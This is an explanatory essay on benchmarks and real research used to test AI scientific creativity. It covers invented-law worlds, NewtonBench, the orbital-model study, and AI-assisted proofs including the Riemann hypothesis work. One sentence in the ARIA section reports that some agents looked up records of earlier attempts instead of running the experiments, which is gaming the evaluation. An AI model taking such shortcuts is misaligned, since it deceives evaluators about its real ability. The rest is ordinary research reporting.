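*Numberwang*, a small pilot experiment from December 2024, tested 11 language models on very simple "laws", which were hidden rules about lists of numbers. It adapted a classic study by the psychologist Peter Wason, in which people try to guess such a rule. Each model started with three lists that followed the rule. In every round, it wrote down six possible rules and proposed five lists of its own, then learned which of those lists followed the real rule. It had up to 19 rounds before it had to answer.

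The models found 11% of the ten rules on average, and four models found none. OpenAI's o1-preview found three and Claude 3.6 Sonnet found four, although it was also the judge. In about a quarter of cases, mostly with smaller models, the answer was not in a readable format. Otherwise, the main problem was confirmation bias. The models often failed to look for evidence against their guesses, despite instructions in the prompt to do so, and some responded to contrary evidence by adding special cases to a wrong rule.

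Success sometimes depended on the first set of guesses. If it contained something close to the true rule, the model could get there through small corrections. For one rule, the examples were:

- 3, 3, 6, 9, 9, 18
- 7, 7, 14, 21
- 4, 4, 8

Here, every number after the first either repeats the previous number or is the sum of the previous two. A model that starts with "each number is the sum of the previous two" only has to allow for repeats. But "every number is a multiple of the first" fits all three examples equally well. If a model starts with that guess and learns that 3, 12, 6 breaks the rule, it can tell that the guess was too broad, but not that the rule involves addition.

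Experiments can rule out a bad idea, but the system has to come up with a better one itself. The pilot provides little evidence about whether models can form new concepts, because all the rules use ordinary arithmetic. One rule was easier than expected, possibly because it resembles the hailstone sequence, a famous number puzzle that was probably in the models' training data.

A larger experiment, planned to run until April 2025, would use a program to generate worlds with made-up names. A world might contain objects called zorples, each with a numerical "zibblosity", and "splorficating" a zorple might double that number. The model would choose experiments, and an automatic lab assistant would report the results. The testers would then check whether the model could predict the results of new experiments or write down the equations.

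The paper described these worlds as clearly out of distribution. The invented names would stop a model from recalling facts about zorples, but doubling a number is familiar whatever the number is called. Such a test could be difficult because many simple causes interact, without requiring any unfamiliar concept.

### Gravity with a different exponent

Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *NewtonBench*, altered real laws of physics. They took 12 laws, including those for gravity, sound and radioactive decay, and made 108 new versions by changing operations or exponents. Each version appears in three experimental setups, which gives 324 tasks. One series of changes to the law of gravity goes like this:

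| Version | Force between two masses |
|---|---|
| Real law | *F* = *G* *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub> / *r*<sup>2</sup> |
| Easy | *F* = *G*′ *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub> / *r*<sup>1.5</sup> |
| Medium | *F* = *G*′ (*m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup> / *r*<sup>1.5</sup> |
| Hard | *F* = *G*′ (*m*<sub>1</sub> + *m*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup> / *r*<sup>1.5</sup> |

In the easy task, the model is told that it is looking for the law of gravity between two masses, and that the laws of the simulated universe may differ from ours. It chooses the two masses and their distance, *r*, and the simulation returns the exact force. It can test up to 20 settings in each of ten rounds, or up to 200 in all, and then submits a formula as a short program.

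OpenAI's GPT-4.1 tried this without being able to run code. It set both masses to 2 and measured a force of 0.00003337 at distance 4 and 0.00001180 at distance 8. Doubling the distance therefore divided the force by about 2.83, which is 2<sup>1.5</sup>. The real law would divide it by 4, which is 2<sup>2</sup>. GPT-4.1 had all the data it needed but missed this difference and submitted the real law. When it could run code, it found that the real law did not fit, tried 71 exponents between 0.5 and 4, and got the right answer.

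The main score is all or nothing. A language model judges whether the submitted formula is mathematically equivalent to the true one, ignoring the value of constants such as *G*′. Exponents have to match, so 2.02 in place of 2 counts as wrong. The judge agreed with human experts on 98.3% of 120 test pairs. A second score measures how well the formula predicts 5,000 new results:

error = √( (1/*N*) Σ (log(*ŷ<sub>i</sub>* + 1) − log(*y<sub>i</sub>* + 1))<sup>2</sup> )

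Here *ŷ<sub>i</sub>* is a predicted value, *y<sub>i</sub>* is the true one, and *N* is the number of results.

In the more complicated setups, the model can't measure the quantity of interest directly. In one, it has to find the law for the speed of sound but can only measure how long an echo takes to return from a wall. That time is known to be twice the distance to the wall divided by the speed, so the model can calculate the speed from it.

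GPT-5 had the best overall accuracy, 72.9%. It found 92.4% of the easy laws when it could measure the result directly, but only 29.9% of the hard ones in the most complicated setups. Models that answer without reasoning at length scored below 10% overall. These scores date from October 2025, so current models would probably do better.

Letting models run code helped the weak ones and slightly hurt most of the strong ones. For example, in a task about heat, Gemini 2.5 Flash without code found that doubling one variable multiplied the heat by about 5.7, and concluded that the exponent was 2.5. With code, it tested a series of formulas with whole-number exponents, ran out of formulas to try, and submitted the real-world law even though its own results had ruled that out. Zheng and colleagues suggest that code leads strong models to refine a formula too early, but they call their evidence only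 suggestive.

Models can't solve NewtonBench by recalling the answers. On an earlier benchmark, which rearranged real formulas, GPT-4.1 got 35% of the answers right without seeing any data. On NewtonBench, every model that Zheng and colleagues tested without data scored zero.

It does much less to rule out borrowed ideas. The researchers' guidelines forbid introducing new variables, and as *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out, the model already knows which variables matter. Zheng and colleagues also prove that an agent could solve every noise-free task mechanically if the law belongs to a finite list of formula types. The agent would take enough measurements, try to fit each type in turn, and keep the only one that worked. The list may be very long, so good guesses save a lot of work, but they are guesses about how to arrange familiar operations. GPT-4.1's successful search through 71 exponents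 needed even less guesswork, because the model had kept the rest of Newton's formula.

A related benchmark, *PhysGym*, varies how much background the agent receives about each problem. This shows how much the agent's results depend on that background, but not how much they depend on what the model learned in training.

### Five worlds and an agent called Albert

The British research funder ARIA went further from textbook physics. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes five virtual worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each has about five rules that contradict what would happen on Earth, and three to six instruments for acting on the world or measuring it. The researchers keep the rules secret to keep them out of training data.

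Their agent, Albert, divides the work between five roles, all played by the same language model:

- The Explorer makes the first observations.
- The Theorist proposes several hypotheses, some riskier than others, and an experiment for each.
- The Director chooses which hypothesis to test next, or decides that the theory is finished.
- The Technician carries out the chosen experiment and may not change the plan.
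- The Chronicler summarises old records when they become too long for the model to read.

After the first observations, the other roles repeat their work for up to 24 hours. Keeping the roles separate helps the researchers see whether a run failed because of poor theories, a bad choice of experiment, careless execution or a detail missing from a summary.

Rowstron and Chadha tested Gemini and GPT models, from Gemini 2.5 Pro to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world and all but one in the causal world. Gemini 3.5 Flash found every causal relationship but only two of the chemistry rules. Neither found more than three of the five rules in any of the ecology, physics and genetics worlds, and those worlds included rules that no model found. GPT-5.5 therefore found at most about 18 of the roughly 25 rules. Scores had risen considerably over the previous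 six months.

The scoring behind these figures was generous. The researchers gave each model three attempts at every world and counted only the best. They gave no credit for a partly correct rule but did not penalize false rules, so a model that listed many guesses could score as well as one that reported only what it had shown. A world with ordinary physics would be a useful check, because any new law a model reported there would be a false alarm. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) includes such a world, a room with three balls and a purely decorative tile, alongside others that each change one law.

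The study doesn't explain why models missed particular rules. The failures it describes in detail are more about how the agents worked. In early runs, some agents looked for records of previous attempts instead of doing the experiments, so the researchers had to isolate the runs from each other. In a separate task, agents had to mix 40 compounds into the best possible material at low cost. This task mainly tests efficient searching, since it gives the agent all the variables and the goal. Gemini models often wrote search programs too large to finish in time, while GPT models usually wrote smaller ones.

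Readers can't judge how strange ARIA's worlds are while the rules remain secret. Rowstron and Chadha themselves worry that worlds created with models' help may suit the models. They also mention the old criticism that models cannot invent new categories, and say they are open to experiments that could settle it.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A system can predict what happens in a world without finding the law behind it. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could predict planetary orbits accurately from their geometry, but he didn't know why planets moved that way. Newton's law of gravity explained the orbits and also applied to falling apples.

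Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could take the same step in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, the study that included Mullainathan's experiment with simulated planetary systems. They used Newton's real law of gravity, but their main model had never read about it because they trained it only on the positions of planets and suns. After training on 10 million simulated solar systems, it predicted orbits in new ones with an *R*<sup>2</sup> above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

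To test whether the model had learned the law of force, the researchers trained it further on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system and had it predict the rest. A physicist who knows Newton's law needs few examples to work out the forces on a planet. A model that had discovered something equivalent should also learn this quickly, but this model's predictions were poor.

They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems. They used symbolic regression to search for a formula that matched the model's predictions, using the two masses and the distance. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, when it should have found Newton's each time. One was cos(cos(2.19 × *m*<sub>1</sub>)), which does not include the distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same method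 recovered Newton's law every time.

The researchers conclude that the model had learned a collection of shortcuts that worked for orbits. Similarly, models trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello often reconstructed the board incorrectly, but got just enough right to determine the legal next moves.

The comparison in the orbital test was somewhat unfair. The force on a planet depends on its mass, but its path hardly does, because a heavier planet also takes more force to move. A model that only had to predict paths therefore had little need to infer the planets' masses, whereas the comparison model was given them. The main model was also small, with 109 million parameters. But The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* notes that the researchers also gave orbital data to o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These large models still produced strange formulas for the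 force, even though Newton's law appeared many times in their training data.

The large models had the right law available but didn't identify it as the one that applied, so a missing concept can't explain their failure. The study is therefore better evidence about scoring than about the limits of machine creativity, because a tester who checked only the predicted orbits would have given the small model nearly full marks for a discovery it hadn't made.

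### Worlds with something hidden

In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) score both prediction and explanation. They also try to make the model work out which quantities matter. They criticize benchmarks like NewtonBench for largely revealing the structure of the problem by giving the model a list of relevant variables at the start.

The 22 simulated worlds contain moving particles. In some, gravity only has an unusual exponent or fades faster than normal. In others, forces vary over time or depend on direction, invisible particles pull on the visible ones, or space has an extra dimension. *EvoSCM* (2026) summarises the 11 public worlds, one of which has hidden classes of particles that attract or repel each other in different ways.

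Suppose a test particle moves towards one particle but away from another that looks identical. No formula that uses only the listed variables can explain both movements. The agent has to assume that the two particles differ in some property its instruments don't measure, and include that property in its law. People took this step in the eighteenth century when they concluded that there were two kinds of electricity. Adding a new quantity to a law is a larger step than finding a new exponent.

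In each round, the agent places particles, chooses their speeds and charges, and decides when to take measurements, which contain some random error. At the end, it submits a program that predicts how particles move and a short written explanation. To pass, the agent must keep its prediction error below 10% of the natural variation in the particles' paths and score at least 0.9 out of 1 on its explanation, which a language model marks using a rubric that experts wrote for that world.

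Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% of the worlds on a single attempt and 50% when the researchers counted the best of five. GPT-5.5 passed 21.7% and 36.4% on the same measures, but would have ranked first if only the accuracy of predictions had counted. It tended to settle on a law early and then adjust the numbers, and its explanations hardly improved after the fourth round of experiments. Opus kept improving with more rounds.

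Both models consistently failed in the worlds with important hidden structure, such as three classes of particle, dark matter or extra dimensions. Wiemann and colleagues blame most failures on too little experimentation. One agent, for example, measured at too few moments to notice that a force was changing over time. They add that GPT-5.5 often never considered the right kind of law, a problem *Numberwang* had found with much simpler rules. They also cite an analysis of AI agents' reasoning in eight scientific fields, in which the agents ignored evidence in 68% of the records and changed their minds because of a refutation in only 26%.

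These results are from May 2026. Models improved quickly on ARC-AGI-3 this year, so newer ones may well have solved some of the worlds with hidden structure. That would show that a model can work out when a quantity is missing and what role that quantity should play, which is a substantial part of scientific creativity.

Even so, it would not show that the model had formed a new concept. Language models have read about electric charge, dark matter and extra dimensions, so an agent that suspects invisible particles is probably applying an idea from real physics. Wiemann and colleagues say their worlds are unusual but not genuinely novel. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), a study of people and models playing ARC-AGI-3, found that both use analogies with familiar concepts and infer some mechanisms before seeing them work.

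None of these studies reports a system that invented a kind of quantity with no precedent in its training data. Most of the worlds could not have revealed such an invention, because designers write the hidden law first, in terms they already understand. Franceschelli and Musolesi raised this difficulty about testing for transformation.

*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* suggests that designers of invented worlds could specify only how small components interact and let larger patterns emerge. They could also make the world too complicated to model in full, so that players would need simpler descriptions that still served their purposes. Physicists can't follow every molecule in a gas, for example, but they can predict a great deal about the gas from its temperature and pressure, which no single molecule has.

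The designer of such a world might not know which summary quantities would be useful, and wouldn't need to. The tester could limit the system's computing power and score its predictions. Since the orbital model predicted well using shortcuts, the tester should also change the conditions, for example by adding more components or altering the container's shape, and see whether the same quantities still work. A person would then have to check whether a successful quantity was new or was temperature under another name.

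## Real research as a test, from proofs to new fields

The designer of an invented world decides its laws beforehand, but in real research nobody has the answer yet. A system that solves an open problem can't have memorised a published solution, and its solution is new to history as well as to the system. The result is also valuable to the researchers who had been looking for it. Testers still have to rule out borrowed insights, help from people, and luck over many attempts.

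### What different achievements demand

Founding a field requires finding questions worth asking, which other people have already done for someone who solves a posed problem. The founder also has to supply concepts and methods for answering those questions. The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Achievement | What the researcher must supply | Who can judge it | How long judgement takes |
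|---|---|---|---|
| Solving a posed problem | A correct answer | A proof-checking program, or specialists | A day to several months |
| Finding a new method | A technique that works on more than one problem | Specialists who try it elsewhere | Weeks to years |
| Forming a concept that others adopt | An idea that people use for their own purposes | Researchers across the field | Usually years |
| Choosing a fruitful question | A problem that teaches people something when they work on it | Later researchers | Years to decades |
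| Founding a field | Questions, concepts and methods that support each other | The people who move into it, and later historians | Decades |

The order is not strict. Anyone can pose a question in a minute, though few people pose good ones, and a problem may be so hard that solving it requires a new concept. But a correct solution doesn't always involve a new concept. The philosopher Eamon Duede, in *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity*, gives the example of adding the numbers from 1 to 100. Gauss noticed that 1 + 100, 2 + 99 and so on make 50 pairs that each add up to 101, so the total is 5,050. A one-line computer program gets the same total by adding the numbers one at a time, without using any pattern in them.

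### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They form 372 families, each with a main result and sometimes its consequences or alternative proofs. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had expanded its tests on problems of this kind because its models had become too capable for its existing mathematics benchmarks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that the model attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, which told it to present a full solution even if the problem was open. On average, each published result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

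Boursorama's *Un modèle mystérieux d'OpenAI réalise des avancées en mathématiques* points out that this is fewer than one published family for every ten problems. A long proof can't be right by luck, so the low rate doesn't mean the successes were guesses. With a rate this low, though, many of the solved problems may have been open only because few people had tried them. Lack of attention can't explain all of them, since Mowshowitz cites a count that includes 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics.

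Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a version in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step of a proof. Such a check doesn't establish whether a result is new or important. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others.

There are also doubts about how much help the model had. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, says in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that people should treat claims about solving problems with one prompt as unverified until they can repeat the results. The blog post *Slopocalypse* asks whether the model drew on mathematicians' private work, which would be contamination even for a problem with no published solution. These doubts concern where the ideas came from and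 do not affect the proofs that Lean has checked.

The most celebrated result was about the Riemann hypothesis, which was one of the few problems that took more than the standard procedure. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the function

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/3<sup>*s*</sup> + …

extended to nearly all complex numbers *s*. He proposed that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, it is zero only where the real part of *s* is exactly 1/2. The zeros determine how far the number of primes up to *x* can stray from the standard estimate. If no zero has a real part above θ, the error is at most about *x*<sup>θ</sup>, ignoring smaller factors. For primes up to 10<sup>24</sup>, that is about 10<sup>12</sup> if Riemann was right.

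OpenAI's model proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, with θ = 7/8. This allows an error as large as 10<sup>21</sup>, but nobody had previously proved the statement for any fixed θ below 1. In *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, Roberts quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University as saying the proof would have earned a person "an instant Fields Medal", the most famous prize in mathematics.

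### Proving the Riemann hypothesis

Six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and an internal version of Claude had a full proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the next day the organisation behind Lean declared "full confidence" in it. People still had to check that the code proved the right statement, and they did this first, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*.

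Alpöge's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives an unusually clear account of who did what. Alpöge came up with the plan to combine two ideas from a simplified version of the problem, and he found the right setting for trying this on the real one. Claude then supplied many of the steps and "far outpaced" him near the end. The mathematician Steven Strogatz described the pair as "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*. The proof therefore shows less clearly what Claude can do alone than a result from a single prompt would.

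Claude came up with the step that Alpöge singled out. The proof derives from an argument by Sergei Stepanov about a related problem, with polynomials in place of whole numbers. To put an upper limit on the number of points on a curve, Stepanov constructed a function with a repeated zero at each one. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at every point, there can be at most 100 points.

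A polynomial's repeated zeros are easy to find because its derivative is also zero there. Whole numbers have no derivative, so it was unclear what could replace repeated zeros. Alpöge and Claude used theta lifts, a known way of turning one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries. They applied one lift after another, and each partly replaced a repeated zero. For a sum over numbers up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of √*X* lifts, or 1,000 lifts for numbers up to a million.

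Alpöge tried to have the proof written out in English and got more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". He admitted he was not yet an expert on the parts Claude had worked out. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) quotes Brian Conrad of Stanford, who found it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof in this state. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge by comparing him to someone who finds the book containing the proof in a library of every possible book, and does not claim to have written it.

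This image understates how hard the search is. In a library of every possible book, nearly all the books are gibberish, and finding the right one is as hard as writing it.

### Old tools or new concepts?

In March the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prize the Riemann hypothesis because a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, which quotes him, judged the proof too long and rough to tell whether it contained ideas useful elsewhere.

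Luke Sernau of Anthropic and his colleagues, working with Claude, have since cut the code to 76,000 lines in five days, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo then explained the main argument in 15 steps. The argument connects prime numbers with elliptic curves and theta functions, and one of its central ideas is constructing objects whose divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size. For example, a positive whole number can't be both divisible by 1,000 and smaller than 1,000.

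Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, went further in a six-page note, described in MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). Holtz considers a weighted sum over primes, sampled only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on, and shows that if the sum stays below a certain limit, the Riemann hypothesis is true. Her argument uses only results published before 20 November. But the note doesn't prove that the sum stays below the limit. That proof depends on the long chain of theta lifts, so the note leaves out the hardest and perhaps most original step.

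This looks more like Tao's new connection than a new type of mathematics, since elliptic curves, theta lifts and Stepanov's argument are all at least decades old. But using a chain that grows with the size of the problem is a new method, and others are already reusing the proof's approach. On 29 November, the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the approach to zeta functions for some other number systems, although its code assumes three outside theorems.

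Some mathematicians were disappointed. Tao said that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically" and compared the work to strip-mining, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University complained that the proof did not answer the question "why?". But James Maynard, a Fields Medallist like Tao, thought it might rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people understood it properly.

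Their complaint is mainly about what people have learned, not whether the proof contains new ideas. Seventeen million lines of code may contain a useful concept that nobody has noticed. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) proposed that a new conceptual idea should make people say "I get it now" and let them build on it, which is a good test. It is too early to apply it to the November proof, because people have had only two weeks to read it.

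Mathematicians have had more time to study the quasi-Riemann proof. Radziwiłł said he had condensed the 49-page argument to half a page. The proof also draws on techniques he had developed earlier with Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech, according to a blog post by kwnorton (2026), *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*. An expert can probably summarize a proof that briefly only if other experts already have names for its ideas, so the half-page summary suggests that the proof makes clever use of known concepts.

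Other researchers quickly reused the argument. Liu's *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) appeared six days after OpenAI's release. It keeps the original proof's formulas and improves its bound of 7/8, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. *Zero-free half-planes for Hecke L-functions over number fields and Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) cites at least five works on the subject from October alone. For *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using ℚ[i]* (2026), a person supplied the idea, GPT-6.1 Sol produced the first proof, and the person then improved it.

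But a paper can cite a result without reusing the idea behind it. *A conditional bound Λ ≤ 0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) assumes OpenAI's theorem and deduces a lower upper bound on a constant that mathematicians had already shown to be at most 0.2. Its author had not examined the proof. Anyone using citations to measure an idea's influence would count this paper, even though it used only the result.

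An older example shows how close a new method can be to an existing idea. In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs in a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A mathematician explains in Gizmodo's *An OpenAI model disproved a famous math conjecture* that the model used number fields, systems that extend the ordinary fractions. People had tried similar approaches, but the model let the degree of the fields, a measure of their complexity, grow with the number of points. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls the result innovative and adds that people substantially improved it within weeks.

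Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who had worked briefly on the problem, wrote that increasing the degree had occurred to him but was "a very scary dynamic" that often fails (quoted in a reader's comment on vzocca's Substack). So at least one person had the key idea and decided not to pursue it. A mathematician may lose months on an approach that fails, while a model can try one in hours. Some of the models' apparent originality may therefore come from how quickly they can test approaches that are likely to fail.

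### An attack on encryption

Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography on 30 November, with results that an internal Claude model had found. A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. Some lattice problems seem to be hard even for quantum computers, and designers of new encryption systems rely on this. According to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), one paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice systems. Lean has checked the proofs.

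The attack is a quantum algorithm for certain lattices with extra structure, and it runs in quasi-polynomial time. A typical quasi-polynomial time is *n*<sup>log₂ *n*</sup> steps for a problem of size *n*. If *n* is 1,024, that is 1,024<sup>10</sup>, or 2<sup>100</sup>, steps, while an exponential algorithm might need 2<sup>1,024</sup>. Even 2<sup>100</sup> steps is far too many to carry out.

A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the two main US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The panel expects the attack to improve. These findings concern security, and an attack can be very important for security without containing a new concept. The results do show that the achievements of 2026 extended beyond questions that interest only pure mathematicians.

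### Why one new concept is not enough

None of this would necessarily satisfy Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. In early 2026, a commenter asked him whether AI solutions to some of Erdős's other problems had changed his mind, and he said very little. He said that proving something new is a much broader category than thinking of a new concept that mathematicians find interesting. He wants to see many such concepts, at a human scientist's standard and pace. He would be alarmed if mathematicians began taking lots of concepts directly from models' reasoning and using them in further theory.

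He wants many because a script that prints definitions could produce a few worthwhile ones. His template comes from topology, in which a space is a set of points together with a rule for which subsets count as "open". The script would print "A topological space where every subset with property P also has property Q", taking P and Q from a long list. With 100 properties, there are 100 × 99 = 9,900 definitions. Most would be useless, but mathematicians do study KC spaces, where P is "compact" and Q is "closed", and submaximal spaces, where P is "dense" and Q is "open".

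If the script had run before anyone thought of these spaces, it would have been the first to produce two useful concepts, but a person would have had to pick them out of the 9,900. A single good concept from a language model might also have been picked out of many failures. That could not explain a steady supply of good concepts with no one sorting through the failures. Benson-Tilsen also says he would be amazed if a model had been the first to think of one of the standard notions of curvature, so quality matters to him as well as quantity.

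Someone in another discussion gave a real example, the *n*-cohesive ring, which they recalled GPT-3 inventing. A ring is a system of numbers that one can add, subtract and multiply. It is *n*-cohesive if, for every prime *p* that divides its characteristic, *p<sup>n</sup>* divides the number of elements that have a multiplicative inverse. The remainders after division by 9 form a ring with characteristic 9, so the only prime to check is 3. Six of the nine remainders (1, 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8) have an inverse. Since 6 is divisible by 3 but not by 9, the ring is 1-cohesive but not 2-cohesive.

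The definition makes sense, and a mathematician found it somewhat interesting. One commenter thought it was probably a fluke, since nobody had a better example almost three years later. Another replied that newer models should produce better flukes.

Benson-Tilsen was also unimpressed by AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models suggest changes to a program and an automatic scorer keeps the versions that work best. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply certain matrices with fewer multiplications. He attributed this to "chewing through" algebra, which he expects machines to do well wherever there is algebra to work on.

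Critics say this kind of argument changes the criterion once AI systems meet it. One commenter predicted that by the time ordinary AI systems can write mathematics papers of a given quality, people will have raised their standard for what is interesting. The commenter also objected that Benson-Tilsen's sense of "interesting" is personal. Benson-Tilsen accepts that his criterion is hard to make precise. But he stated it before the 2026 results, so he isn't changing it when he points out that a list of solved problems is not a list of concepts.

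A tester could keep the standard from shifting by choosing a measure in advance. One option would be to count how often unrelated researchers find a new use, within two years, for a definition introduced in an AI-written paper, and compare that with the rate for papers by people. If one human paper in 200 introduces such a definition, OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would contain three or four at the same rate. So few would be easy to overlook at first, and finding none might just be bad luck.

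The other common reply is that most human scientists would fail. When Benson-Tilsen gives original mathematical concepts as an example of what AI won't soon produce, people tell him he is describing the height of intellectual work. He answers that he chose mathematics because missing concepts are easy to see there. He thinks many smaller feats, such as picking up a knack or finding an analogy that makes a situation clear, need the same kind of creativity but are hard to turn into tasks. In his view, children perform such feats constantly, and a few of them later use roughly the same faculties to make discoveries.

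This is a reasonable defence of his view of people, but it means his test can't rule out creativity. A system that produced many good concepts would almost certainly be creative, but one that produced none might still have the everyday creativity that he credits to children.

### Choosing what to work on

OpenAI's model worked on questions that mathematicians had already posed, and so did Alpöge and Claude, whose question came from Riemann. *Slopocalypse* says mathematicians reward each other for solving such problems only because this usually brings new understanding, and complains that OpenAI collected the solutions without the understanding. Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* argues that judging which questions and answers matter will become the scarcer skill.

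A failed attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis is weak evidence that a model can help find a good question. Jarred Sumner of Anthropic asked Claude to prove the hypothesis in late July last summer. Live Science's *AI's failed attempt to crack the Riemann hypothesis* reports that the two settled on a more realistic target after more than 600 approaches failed. Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math* reports that Claude then raised the proportion of zeros known to lie on Riemann's line to at least 67.2%. Anthropic calls this an unintended by-product and says it shows that models can extend the reach of mathematicians' ideas.

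The new target was fruitful. Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine confirmed the result by a more intuitive method and then went beyond it. But people had been trying to raise this percentage for decades, so Claude and Sumner picked an existing question instead of inventing one.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested judgement directly in *TASTE*. They showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which of each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, and the researchers estimated that people would agree 77% of the time. Guessing would score 50%. With only 92 pairs, chance often shifts a score by five points and sometimes by ten, so even the best model may have been doing little better than guessing. Sarah Wang reran the test in November for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two newer models scored near 50% and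 one scored below it.

This test judges value by expert opinion, which is unreliable. People's estimated score shows that experts often disagree, and ratings of research ideas have predicted poorly how the projects turn out. A model with no useful judgement would score about 50%, which is close to the observed score. A model could in principle also score badly because its judgements were better than the experts', but nothing suggests that this happened.

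In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. The contrast between the Riemann proof and *TASTE* fits this wider pattern well. One likely reason is that developers can train a model by rewarding it millions of times for proofs that a program accepts. No program can check whether a research question was worth asking, and waiting ten years to find out is too slow for training.

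The gap reflects what people can score, so it may not separate uncreative work from creative work. Claude's chain of theta lifts, for example, was an inventive step towards a checkable goal. A model may also be doing better at open-ended work than anyone can measure.

### Inventing a whole field

In late 2023 Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk, predicted on an online forum that language models would not "autonomously invent whole new fields" or revolutionise technology. One commenter replied that DeepMind had just announced 2.2 million new crystals, and that if this was not a revolution, one of the next fifty papers like it would be.

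Ruthenis replied that the important word was "autonomously". He was looking for a system that could run a whole research cycle by itself. When it met a problem it couldn't solve, it would work out what it needed to learn, design and carry out a way to learn it, apply the findings, and move on to the next problem. People at DeepMind had chosen the goal, built the system for it and decided what to do with the crystals.

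He compared this to trillions of people generating random text and publishing only the pages that happen to contain important proofs. They would eventually make discoveries, but the credit would belong to whoever chose the pages. Ruthenis thought the same point applied to language models, even though they start from much better guesses than random text. It applies less to proofs now that Lean can reject incorrect ones without a person's help, but someone still has to decide which correct proofs are worth having.

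Another commenter thought this focus on the last step was a bias. Robots could make and measure all the crystals, and a scientist would only have to write a formula that ranked them for some use. The commenter argued that most research is hard work rather than inspiration, so automating the work would transform the world even if people kept supplying the ideas. Ruthenis agreed that it would, but he was worried about losing control of AI, and he didn't think that would happen while people were still part of the cycle.

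When the first commenter asked for something smaller that would change his mind, Ruthenis proposed a test based on writing software:

1. Someone gives the system an ordinary goal, such as writing a program for a certain kind of analysis.
2. While writing it, the system runs into a mathematical problem that nobody has solved.
3. It recognises the problem, instead of inventing an answer or using the nearest existing formula where it doesn't apply.
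4. It develops new theory, splits off smaller problems as they come up, and checks its results.
5. It ends up with several layers of new abstractions, each built on the one before and all suited to the original goal.
6. The program works about as well as one by a human programmer.

Ruthenis added that one success would not count. Systems should be able to do this regularly, without much human preparation, and in most fields rather than a few favourable ones. He worried that a system might pass by applying existing mathematics from one field to another.

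The commenter objected that very few people alive could do this without help, and compared it to asking whether a machine can write a symphony. Someone else replied that they could write one, because advanced composition classes require it. If the test is about an ability that all people have, there should be some everyday sign of it. Ruthenis said he was unhappy to offer only such a high bar, but he did not know of a lower one.

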